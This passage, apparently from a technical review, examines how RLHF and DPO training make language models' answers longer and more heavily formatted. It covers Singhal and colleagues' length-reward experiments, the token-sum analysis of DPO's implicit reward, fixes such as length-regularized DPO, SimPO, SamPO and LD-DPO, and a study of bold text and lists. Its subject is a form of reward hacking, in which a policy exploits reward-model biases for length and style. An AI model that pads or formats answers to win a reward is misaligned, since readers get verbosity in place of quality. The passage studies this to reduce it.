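The disproportionate growth that Park and colleagues saw with DPO also occurs in reinforcement learning. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained Reddit summarization models on data in which preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones. After RLHF, the models' summaries were about twice as long. They also trained a helpful assistant on data in which about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After RLHF, about half of the assistant's answers did.

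The researchers had hoped to prevent such effects by averaging the scores of five reward models. They trained all five on the same preferences but started each from a separately pretrained language model, so that their errors would differ. Averaging improved the trained policies overall, but it didn't stop answers from growing longer or using more lists, because all five reward models gave such answers higher scores.

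Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that this happens because the policy starts to produce outputs unlike those in the preference data. If nearly all the summaries in the data are short, the reward models have learned little about very long ones. They may all extrapolate the same slight trend, so that their agreement looks like confidence. This could also explain the lists, although the data contained no overall preference for them.

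The KL penalty limits the growth in length. When Shen and colleagues trained a summarization model with $\beta = 0.05$, its summaries had an average length of 51. Without the penalty, the average was 220. GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries 58% of the time.

Optimization can also make outputs shorter, depending on what is rewarded. In a third task, Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded summaries only for consistency with the source text. The summaries quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers, since a summary that claims less has fewer chances to be wrong.

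Answers can also grow longer without any preference labels. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Mahmoud and colleagues on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt. They scored answers with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. Criteria that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers to the same prompt tended to meet more of them. Criteria that required something to be absent showed no such relationship with length and carried too little weight to make shorter answers score higher.

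## How much of RLHF's measured improvement is length

After RLHF, a model's answers usually score higher with the reward model and are usually preferred by judges to the SFT model's answers. If the answers have also become longer, length could account for much of both gains. Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that, on two of their three datasets, most of the gain in reward came from longer answers, and a reward based only on length worked about as well as a learned one. In 2026 experiments with newer reward models, gains were still large after a correction for length, though nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 measurements on these models.

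### The experiment

Singhal and colleagues started from publicly available SFT versions of Llama-7B, a small language model from Meta. They used three sets of preference pairs:

- WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of answers to general questions.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the StackExchange question-and-answer sites. The preferred answer is the one with more upvotes.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of assistant replies with synthetic labels. A language model wrote both replies under different instructions, for example with a request for unhelpful output added for one of them, and the instructions determine the label.

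For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model and then used it to train a policy with PPO. They compared the policy with the SFT model using AlpacaFarm, which simulates human raters with 12 automated annotators built on OpenAI models. The annotators chose the policy's answer over the SFT model's 58% of the time on both WebGPT and Stack, and 63% of the time on RLCD.

### Reward gains at equal length

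The researchers sorted the answers of both models by length into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within a bucket, answers are about equally long, so a difference in score between the two models must come from something else. They averaged these differences, weighting each bucket by its share of all the answers:

$$\text{non-length gain} = \sum_b w_b\,\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{PPO}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{SFT}}\big)$$

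Here $\bar r_b$ is a model's average score in bucket $b$, and $w_b$ is the bucket's weight. Dividing the result by the total gain in reward gives the share that isn't due to length.

Suppose a reward model gives the SFT model's short answers about eggs 0 points on average and its long ones 1 point. The SFT model writes long answers 20% of the time, and the trained policy writes them 80% of the time. Training also raises the average score at each length by 0.1 points. The overall average rises by 0.7 points, from 0.2 to 0.9. Writing long answers more often accounts for 0.6 of that gain, and the other 0.1, or 14%, is unrelated to length.

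| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, answers of a given length scored almost the same before and after training. Length accounted for the smallest share of the improvement on Stack. The researchers attribute this partly to the SFT model's answers already being close to the length limit, which left the policy little room to add words.

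On WebGPT and Stack, the two models' answers also overlapped little in length, so few buckets held many answers from both. The researchers repeated the calculation with a KL penalty three times as strong to increase the overlap. The non-length shares were then 15.1%, 56.5% and 19.1%, so the pattern doesn't depend on the small overlap.

The calculation counts any reward from added content as a gain from length. For example, if a policy learns to add a useful explanation, its answers move into longer buckets, and any reward for the explanation is attributed to length. The 98% for WebGPT can include gains like this, so it does not measure how much of the improvement came from padding.

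It also assumes that the reward model's scores are accurate. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward model against a stronger one that stood in for human preference. The two agreed on 76% of comparisons when the policy's answers resembled the preference data, but on only 58% when the answers contained tokens that a model of that data had ruled out. Such answers became more common as training went on.

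### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues next replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores content:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is 1 for an answer of exactly $L$ tokens and falls steadily as the answer gets shorter or longer. $L$ is 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. On WebGPT, any answer of 78 tokens earns 0.5, regardless of its content.

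For comparison, they also lengthened answers without further training, by drawing eight answers from the SFT model and keeping the longest. The table shows how often the simulated annotators preferred each method's answers to the SFT model's, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
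| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets, so by this measure, training the reward models on preference labels added little beyond what a word count provides.

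The results for WebGPT and RLCD don't fit the explanation that the automated annotators simply rated longer answers higher. On those datasets, the longest of eight answers was longer than the length-trained policy's but did barely better than the SFT model, or worse. On WebGPT, the length-trained policy also came within two points of the policy trained on the learned reward, with answers about half as long.

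Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty made the difference. A policy can easily add words by repeating itself, but the SFT model would seldom write such text, so repetition incurs a large penalty. The policy can reach the target length with a smaller penalty by writing more descriptively. Without the penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD became much longer but won less often, which supports this account. The longest of eight random answers may also be long because it drifted off topic, though Singhal and colleagues don't test that explanation.

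On Stack, all four methods produced answers close to the 256-token limit and won 57% to 59% of the time. Selecting long answers reproduced the whole improvement, even though length explained less of the reward gain on Stack than on any other dataset. The reward model apparently gave higher scores for something other than length that the annotators didn't value.

*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) still cites the experiment as evidence that length explains most of the apparent gain from RLHF. This slightly overstates the result for WebGPT and RLCD. Annotators judged the answers better after training on a length reward, but not when the answers were made longer by other means. The training had also changed something else about the writing, although the reward was based only on length.

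### How the reward models came to depend on length

The researchers generated eight answers to the same prompt and correlated the answers' lengths with their reward scores. Comparing answers to a single prompt matters because some questions need longer answers than others.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the labels | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
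| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after balancing the data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation after balancing the data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

The labels favor longer answers only slightly, yet the scores follow length closely. Noise in the labels could explain much of this. If lengths and scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.72 means that the longer of two answers gets the higher score about 76% of the time. The WebGPT reward model matches the label in 61.5% of pairs. If it is equally accurate whether it picks the longer or the shorter answer, the longer answer should carry the label in

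$$0.76 \times 0.615 + 0.24 \times 0.385 \approx 56\%$$

of pairs, which is almost exactly the observed figure. The same calculation gives 57% for Stack and 64% for RLCD, also close to the real figures. This is only a rough check, because the correlations and the accuracies come from different sets of answers.

To see what the reward models were learning, the researchers trained them for five epochs (passes through the data) and recorded how far the preferred answer's score exceeded the rejected one's in each training pair. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the models had learned little from them. When the two scores were far apart, the longer answer usually had the higher one, whether or not raters had preferred it. This pattern was strongest on WebGPT, which also had the smallest non-length gain.

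The researchers then balanced the data by discarding pairs until preferred answers were shorter as often as they were longer, and by similar margins. Balancing was bound to reduce accuracy somewhat, since it leaves fewer pairs and removes a feature that helps predict the labels. But on WebGPT, accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance, so a model of this size could learn almost nothing from those comparisons without length.

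Balancing removed the correlation on Stack but left most of it on RLCD. Helpful replies in RLCD may have other features that usually take more words, so a reward model that learns those features would still favor length.

PPO itself doesn't seem to cause the growth. When the researchers trained a reward model on harmlessness judgments, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, probably because short refusals are often harmless. PPO with that reward model did not make answers longer.

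### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues tested four separate changes to the PPO stage: tripling the KL penalty, dropping long answers from training, subtracting a length penalty from the reward, and rescaling rewards by their recent average and spread. They also tested three changes to the preference data: balancing it, training on only the half of the pairs that were hardest for the reward model, and adding mismatched pairs in which an answer to the right question counts as better than an answer to a different one.

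The next table shows how often the simulated annotators preferred each resulting policy to the standard PPO policy, with average token counts in brackets. A dash means the paper reports no result, usually because training failed to raise the reward.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No PPO (SFT model) | 42% (100) | 42% (203) | 37% (59) |
| Stronger KL penalty | 45% (120) | 45% (250) | 43% (97) |
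| Long answers dropped | 48% (127) | – | – |
| Length penalty | – | – | 44% (72) |
| Rescaled rewards | 49% (128) | 46% (249) | 41% (82) |
| Balanced pairs | – | 57% (148) | 44% (82) |
| Hard pairs only | 44% (141) | 44% (244) | 50% (97) |
| Mismatched pairs added | 49% (139) | 58% (256) | 44% (112) |

No change worked on every dataset, and in all but one case the answers still became longer than the SFT model's. The exception was balancing on Stack, where answers shrank from 203 tokens to 148 and annotators preferred them to the 257-token answers from standard PPO. So a reward model can learn something useful other than length if the data contain it. But part of that preference may be because standard PPO's answers averaged the 256-token limit, so many of them probably broke off mid-sentence.

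WebGPT offers the best evidence that much of the added length did not improve answers. Three of the changes cut answers from 230 tokens to between 127 and 139, and annotators showed no significant preference for the longer answers. With 500 prompts per comparison, a difference of a few points could have gone undetected, but any benefit from the extra 90 to 100 tokens must have been small.

### Limits of the 2023 result

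All the policies had 7 billion parameters, and the researchers trained only small add-on matrices rather than the whole model. A stronger reward model might have learned more from the same labels. The researchers tested this with reward models based on Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, which were only slightly more accurate. This makes it less likely that reward model size was the main problem, but the increase in size was small, and the test did not examine the quality of the data.

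The study also has no human ratings of the trained models' answers. Its annotators were language models, and the researchers acknowledge that such models often favor length. The comparisons with the longest of eight answers and with the shortened WebGPT policies show that length alone didn't decide the annotators' choices, but they can't show what people would have chosen.

The study also doesn't rule out that the longer answers were better. One WebGPT prompt asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet can separate. The SFT model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, the model correctly chose iron and aluminum nails, then spent most of a long paragraph on why a magnet couldn't separate the others. Another prompt asks why adults don't roll out of bed. The SFT model gave a single sentence about muscle memory, while the PPO model gave a long list of reasons and oddly concluded that staying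 in bed is mostly a matter of choice and comfort. Two published examples can't establish how often the extra words helped, and the bucket calculation would attribute the points for either answer to length.

### Newer reward models

Fein and colleagues measured the same kind of correlation in five reward models, four of them near the state of the art. They scored 64 answers to each of 512 prompts and correlated length with reward separately for each prompt. The correlations ranged from −0.06 to +0.17, far below the 0.55 to 0.72 in Singhal and colleagues' experiment.

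Better reward models probably account for only part of this drop. The correlation is only +0.17 even for a 2023 model that clearly favors verbose answers in Fein and colleagues' other tests, so the prompts and answers must matter too. When Fein and colleagues pooled answers to different prompts from RewardBench 2, another test of reward models, the correlation was 0.61 for the 2023 model and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the newer ones. However, pooling can raise the correlation because some prompts need longer answers.

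The nearest modern counterpart to the 2023 experiment uses one of these newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had a correlation of +0.13. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 conversational prompts. The trained model's length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a judge would prefer its answers if they were as long as the baseline's, rose from 4.3% to 61.2%, while its median answer grew only from 668 to 729 tokens.

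Most of that rise probably has little to do with human preferences. Qwen3-4B-Base had not been fine-tuned on example answers, and a quarter of its answers on a second set of prompts, Arena-Hard, reached the 4,096-token limit. Almost any training that taught it to answer and stop would have helped. When Yin and colleagues rewarded it only for correct answers to math problems, its length-controlled win rate still rose to 29.9%, and its conversational answers became shorter.

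Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is a fairer comparison with Singhal and colleagues' SFT models because it could already follow instructions. Rewarding it for correct math answers raised its length-controlled win rate from 20.8% to 23.3%, while training it with the reward model on conversational prompts raised it to 35.1%. So a current reward model can improve the win rate more than a cruder reward does, even after correcting for length. But the cruder reward here was for correct math, and a length-only reward might have done better.

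Length still contributed to the gains in raw win rate. The Qwen model trained on conversational prompts had a raw win rate of 68.8%, 7.6 points above its length-controlled win rate. In a run that mixed math and conversational prompts, the difference was 14.1 points. Between the fifth and tenth epochs of the conversational run, the raw rate rose by 11.9 points and the length-controlled rate by 2.7. Over the last five epochs, the length-controlled rate rose faster than the raw rate. These are single training runs, so the timing may differ in other runs.

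On Arena-Hard, correcting for both length and markdown lowered the trained Qwen model's win rate from 79.4% to 77.0%. Yin and colleagues couldn't calculate the corrected score for the untrained model, so how much of the improvement came from style is unknown. Changing the judge from Qwen2-72B-Instruct to Gemini 3.8 Flash had a much larger effect, lowering the length-controlled win rate from 61.2% to 21.9%. The model trained with a reward model still beat the models rewarded only for correct answers.

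Training can still make current models' answers much longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's responses on Arena-Hard, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A length-aware version of GRPO raised the model's score from 77.2 to 92.8 while keeping the average at 1,178 tokens. This gain was at least comparable to the one from ordinary GRPO, so achieving it didn't require the extra thousand tokens.

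When a model reasons before it answers, longer output may not mean longer answers. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its own models, describes a rapid increase in response length during RLHF, most of it in the reasoning trace. The reward model scored only the final answer, so a bias toward long answers can't directly explain the longer reasoning.

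## Length growth in direct preference optimization

Models trained with DPO often write much longer answers than they did before, even though DPO has no separate reward model that could favor long answers and the policy doesn't write answers during training. Researchers have offered two explanations. One is that the model extrapolates a slight preference for long answers in the training pairs, and the other is that the DPO loss itself gives long answers too much weight. Both explanations depend on a reward that DPO defines implicitly.

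### A reward that adds up over tokens

Under the objective used in RLHF, the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

The rescaling factor $Z$ depends on the prompt but not on the answer, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. DPO puts the remaining term into the Bradley–Terry loss. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

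$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

The implicit reward of an answer is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is positive if training has made the answer more probable and negative if training has made it less probable.

A model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum:

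$$\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Suppose training makes every token of an answer about 2% more probable, a log-ratio of 0.02 per token. The log-ratios sum to 2 for an answer of 100 tokens and 4 for an answer of 200. With $\beta = 0.1$, the rewards are 0.2 and 0.4, so the longer answer gets twice the reward for the same improvement per token.

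Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that this makes DPO depend on length, beyond any length bias already in the data. They say DPO overestimates the reward when the preferred answer is longer and underestimates it when the preferred answer is shorter, so pairs with longer preferred answers dominate training.

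The gradient only partly supports this. Writing $\Delta$ for the difference between the two implicit rewards, the gradient of the loss is

$$-\beta\, \sigma(-\Delta)\, \big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l)\big]$$

The weight $\sigma(-\Delta)$ shrinks as $\Delta$ grows, so an overestimated reward makes a pair count for less. But the bracket has one term per token, so a winner of 200 tokens contributes twice as many terms as one of 100. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a weight of 0.5 and only the number of terms differs. The argument is therefore strongest for early training.

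Long rejected answers also contribute more terms, which push in the other direction. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that the two effects don't cancel, because making a long answer less probable doesn't necessarily make a short one more probable. They also offer a proof that DPO is sensitive to length, in which they show that the loss is $\pi(y_l)/\pi(y_w)$ times as sensitive to $\pi(y_w)$ as to $\pi(y_l)$. This ratio is usually very large when the preferred answer is longer, since each additional token lowers an answer's probability.

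However, training changes the model's parameters, and the ratio disappears from the gradient with respect to those parameters. In the formula above, both answers have the same weight, $\sigma(-\Delta)$. The proof therefore adds little to the simpler point about the number of tokens.

The sum over tokens follows from the objective and is not itself a mistake. A policy at the exact optimum would assign the correct difference in reward to two answers of any length. Any harm must come from what the model learns from limited data before it reaches that optimum.

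### Answers outside the range of the data

The doubling of answer length mentioned earlier comes from the first study of length growth in DPO, which Park and colleagues published in March 2024. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogue data and on TL;DR, a Reddit summarization dataset. Preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones in both datasets (37.9 tokens against 35.2 in TL;DR), but the trained models' answers had lengths well outside the usual range of the training data. A smaller $\beta$, which weakens the KL penalty, led to longer answers.

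To explain the growth, Park and colleagues calculated the implicit reward of answers from the dataset and from the trained model. The reward had little or no correlation with length in the dataset's answers, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance in the model's answers. They conclude that the implicit reward favors length mainly outside the data it was trained on. Eisenstein and colleagues had suggested something similar for ordinary reward models, whose training data also contained few very long answers.

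Part of that correlation would probably appear even if the model had no preference for length. When a model writes text, its expected log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. Longer answers therefore tend to get a higher implicit reward simply because the model wrote them. Scoring long answers from another source would be a better test of whether the reward extrapolates.

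On the dialogue data, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch, and the win rate peaked there. Further training increased length and KL divergence but not the win rate. This fits the idea that a model learns simple features first, but GPT-4 was the judge, and its bias toward longer answers may have contributed to the early peak.

### A penalty for each token

Park and colleagues' remedy subtracts a cost $\alpha$ for every token from the reward in the original objective:

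$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The ideal policy is now proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{(r(y) - \alpha|y|)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward that explains the raters' choices gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z + \alpha|y|$$

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry loss produces length-regularized DPO:

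$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\right)$$

The length term has a plus sign, even though the aim is to penalize length, because the expression inside the sigmoid predicts the rater's choice. If the preferred answer is longer, the length term already explains part of that choice, which leaves less for the policy to learn from the pair.

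Take $\alpha = 0.01$ and two answers that differ by 100 tokens, at the start of training, when the implicit rewards are equal. The length term is $+1$ if the preferred answer is longer and $-1$ if it is shorter. The gradient weight is then

| Preferred answer | Ordinary DPO | Length-regularized DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens longer | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 100 tokens shorter | 0.50 | 0.73 |

A pair in which the shorter answer won therefore has almost three times the weight of a pair in which the longer answer won. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) has a minus sign before the length term, which would swap the two weights and encourage longer answers. But the survey's own objective subtracts $\alpha|y|$ from the reward, so its length term should also have a plus sign.

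To test the method, Park and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 256 of each model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. For a given $\beta$, the penalty made answers much shorter without a statistically significant change in the win rate on either dataset.

The improvement was clearer when answers were similar in length. Models trained with a small $\beta$ and a length penalty wrote answers about as long as those from ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.5$, but had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. Ordinary DPO kept its answers short here only because the large $\beta$ held the model near its starting point. A separate length penalty let the model move further from that point and improve in other ways.

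The penalty also let useful training continue longer. After two epochs on the dialogue data, the penalized model had a higher win rate than the ordinary one. Its answers were just over half as long, and its KL divergence was less than 40% as large.

The penalty is the same for every token, whether the token belongs to an important warning or to filler. In the egg example, it penalizes the remark about altitude as much as an equally long suggestion to add toast. Choosing $\alpha$ therefore means deciding how much useful detail to give up to remove padding.

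### Repeated rounds of training

Length can grow further when developers repeat DPO on a model's own answers. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, in three rounds. The first round used ready-made preference pairs. In each later round, the current model wrote two answers to every prompt, a reward model picked the better one, and the researchers ran DPO on the resulting pairs.

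The latest version of the model became the reference model for the next round. The KL penalty therefore limited how much the model changed in each round, but did not directly limit its total distance from the original model.

The researchers evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which an automated judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. After three rounds of ordinary DPO, answers were almost three times as long as GPT-4 Turbo's. The model's raw win rate was 57.6%, but its length-controlled win rate was 45.5%. With a length penalty, the raw rate was 50.3% and the length-controlled rate was 50.5%, and answers were about as long as GPT-4 Turbo's.

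The very long answers didn't always raise the win rate, even without a length correction. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, the model's raw win rate was 22.1% after ordinary DPO on the first set of pairs and 18.1% after three rounds. Three rounds with the penalty gave 20.7%.

One of the very long answers explains why the moon is visible during the day. It introduces a detailed explanation and then lists several numbered causes. One of the listed causes is that a full moon is almost as luminous as the sun, which is false.

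Answers became 50% longer in the first round, when the researchers used no length penalty. The penalty in later rounds kept answers near that length but didn't shorten them. The researchers had left it out of the first round because most top models on AlpacaEval 2 already gave answers of about that length. They therefore based their target length on other models on a leaderboard and didn't separately test how much detail readers needed. They acknowledge that length differs from verbosity, and suggest training a reward model to recognize verbosity directly.

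### Averaging over tokens

Dividing an answer's score by its length removes the advantage that comes from having more tokens. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, do this with a reward that has no reference model:

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi(y)$$

This is the average log-probability per token, multiplied by $\beta$. The training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{SimPO}}(y_w) - r_{\text{SimPO}}(y_l) - \gamma\big)$$

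With a target margin $\gamma$, the preferred answer must lead by $\gamma$, rather than zero, for the loss to assign it a 50% chance of winning. Training therefore continues to widen the gap between the two answers.

Averaging log-probabilities over tokens is especially important when there is no reference model. If every token has a log-probability of $-1$, a 200-token answer has a total of $-200$ and a 100-token answer has a total of $-100$. For the longer answer to have the higher total, training would have to raise its average log-probability per token above $-0.5$, assuming the shorter answer's total stayed the same. With averaging, both answers score $-1$, so neither starts at a disadvantage.

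When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging, the models produced long, repetitive text. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for a version of Mistral 7B that began with simple supervised fine-tuning, and from 32.1% to 19.1% for a version its developers had already trained to follow instructions.

SimPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO in all four settings that Meng and colleagues tested, by 3.8 to 6.4 points. On AlpacaEval 2, its answers were 13% to 26% longer than DPO's in three settings and 3% shorter in the fourth. Meng and colleagues say that SimPO's length-controlled win rates are consistently higher than its raw ones, and they take this as a sign that it barely exploits length. But in their results for the instruction-tuned Mistral model, SimPO's raw rate was higher, at 34.8% compared with 32.1%.

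Meng and colleagues also tried averaging in ordinary DPO, which keeps the reference model. Averaging raised the length-controlled win rate of the simpler Mistral model from 15.1% to 21.0%, almost matching SimPO, but lowered that of the instruction-tuned model from 26.8% to 21.7%. They attribute the difference to the training pairs. Preferred answers tended to be longer than rejected ones in the simpler model's pairs, while the two had similar lengths in the instruction-tuned model's pairs.

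Results from Meng and colleagues bear on the dispute over whether the data or the loss causes the growth. DPO adds up token log-ratios in every setting, but its effect on length varied widely. In the two settings that used existing preference pairs, DPO made answers 46% and 62% longer than the starting model's. In the other two, they sampled five answers to each prompt from the starting model and paired the ones a ranking model rated best and worst. There, DPO made answers 8% longer in one setting and 2% shorter in the other.

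The loss alone therefore can't determine how much answers grow. These settings don't isolate the data's effect, though, because the starting models also differed. The two models whose answers grew most started with the shortest answers, which left more room for growth.

### Sampling or discounting the extra tokens

Lu and colleagues keep the reference model but compare equal numbers of tokens. Their method, SamPO, randomly selects as many tokens from each answer as the shorter one contains, then adds up only those tokens' log-ratios. If the 200-token answer from the earlier example is paired with a 100-token answer, SamPO uses only 100 tokens from the longer one, and its sum is 2 instead of 4.

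The researchers prefer sampling to averaging because averaging hides differences between tokens. But averaged over many random selections, an answer's score under SamPO is its mean per-token log-ratio multiplied by the shorter answer's length. SamPO is therefore closely related to DPO with averaging, but adds random variation from the selection of tokens.

To show that DPO depends on length, Lu and colleagues divided a dataset into two groups of 27,000 pairs, one in which the preferred answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They report that DPO's implicit rewards were biased in the expected directions. The experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the loss from that of the data, because a model could predict every label in the first group by choosing the longer answer. Almost any training method might learn a preference for length from such data.

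Liu, Bai and colleagues' method, LD-DPO, keeps all the tokens but discounts some of them. It counts both answers in full up to the length $m$ of the shorter one, then gives the longer answer's remaining tokens a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\log \hat\pi(y) = \sum_{t \le m} \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}) + \lambda \sum_{t > m} \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, and setting $\lambda = 0$ removes everything after the cutoff from the sum. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the log-ratios of the 200-token answer sum to 3.

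The discount depends on a token's position, not on what it adds. If the short egg answer is paired with the long one, the cutoff falls within the long answer's description of lowering the egg into the water. The instruction to cook for six minutes comes after the cutoff, so it is discounted, while the heading counts in full. SamPO can select tokens from anywhere in the answer, so it doesn't have this problem.

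The best values of $\lambda$ suggest that the extra tokens contain useful information. For the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, reducing $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.5 made answers much shorter and improved their scores. Reducing it further had little effect on length but lowered the scores. The best values for the other two instruction-tuned models were 0.3 and 0.6.

Long rejected answers apparently contribute to length growth about as much as long preferred ones. In another experiment, the average length fell from 393 tokens to 352 when the researchers applied the discount only to preferred answers, and to 351 when they applied it only to rejected answers. Applying it to both reduced the average to 308. The researchers mainly attribute the growth to long preferred answers, arguing that making a rejected answer less likely may not affect length, but these results count against that explanation.

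### How the methods compare

Liu, Bai and colleagues tested all of these losses on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The table gives each loss's AlpacaEval 2 results, averaged over the six models.

| Method | Change to DPO | Length-controlled win rate | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 19.7% | 285 |
| DPO | – | 21.8% | 337 |
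| Length-regularized DPO | Adds a cost per token | 22.5% | 278 |
| SimPO | Averages over tokens, adds a margin, drops the reference model | 21.7% | 316 |
| SamPO | Samples equal numbers of tokens | 23.0% | 316 |
| LD-DPO | Discounts the longer answer's extra tokens | 25.4% | 270 |

Ordinary DPO made answers longer at all six starting points, by 8% to 41%, so the doubling that Park and colleagues saw doesn't happen in every setup. LD-DPO had the highest length-controlled win rate each time. Its answers were 8% to 39% shorter than DPO's on AlpacaEval 2, close to the 10–40% that Liu, Bai and colleagues give in their summary. On MT-Bench, they were 6% to 24% shorter.

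The comparison probably overstates LD-DPO's advantage. Its developers tried ten values of $\lambda$ and apparently reported the best, but used the same published settings for SimPO and length-regularized DPO throughout. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO needs different settings for different models. When they tuned both SimPO and DPO on the instruction-tuned Llama 3, SimPO scored 44.7% and DPO 40.3%. In Liu, Bai and colleagues' test, SimPO scored 39.1% and DPO 40.2%. Different judges may also have affected the results.

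All these comparisons date from 2024 and use models with at most 13 billion parameters, so the ranking may not apply to current systems. The finding that DPO can improve a model without making its responses longer is better supported, because several groups achieved this with different changes to the loss.

Models trained with these changes can still learn a bias from the labels. SimPO and SamPO stop an answer from gaining reward just by having more tokens, but if raters choose padded answers, training still makes the wording of those answers more probable. LD-DPO weakens this effect only for tokens past the cutoff. Length-regularized DPO can offset a preference for length, but only by penalizing useful tokens too. None of the losses has a term for formatting or tone, so a model trained with any of them could still learn to prefer a short answer with a heading and bold text to an equally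 good one in plain sentences.

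## Lists, bold text, headers and emoji

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) studies how preferences for formatting reach a trained model. In an example from the paper, a user asks a chatbot to categorize a news headline about a Banksy exhibit. Two models both answer "Arts & Culture", but one puts the words in bold, and its answer wins the comparison.

Formatting is easier to optimize than content. A judge can see bold text before reading the answer, and a model can add it to almost any response with a few asterisks in markdown, the plain-text notation that most chatbots use for formatting. An accurate answer needs knowledge that changes from question to question and that the model may not have. During reinforcement learning, a habit of adding bold can therefore earn a little reward on nearly every prompt, while a fact about boiling eggs helps only on prompts about eggs.

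### What people, GPT-4 and reward models prefer

Zhang and colleagues first counted patterns in existing comparisons. The human preferences were 49,865 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' answers. GPT-4's preferences were 169,927 of its verdicts on AlpacaEval. Each cell gives the share of preferred answers with the pattern, then the share of rejected ones.

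| Pattern | Arena visitors | GPT-4 on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 7.6% / 4.5% | 42.8% / 16.8% |
| Lists | 38.8% / 31.7% | 61.7% / 50.0% |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5% / 15.8% | 23.3% / 21.8% |
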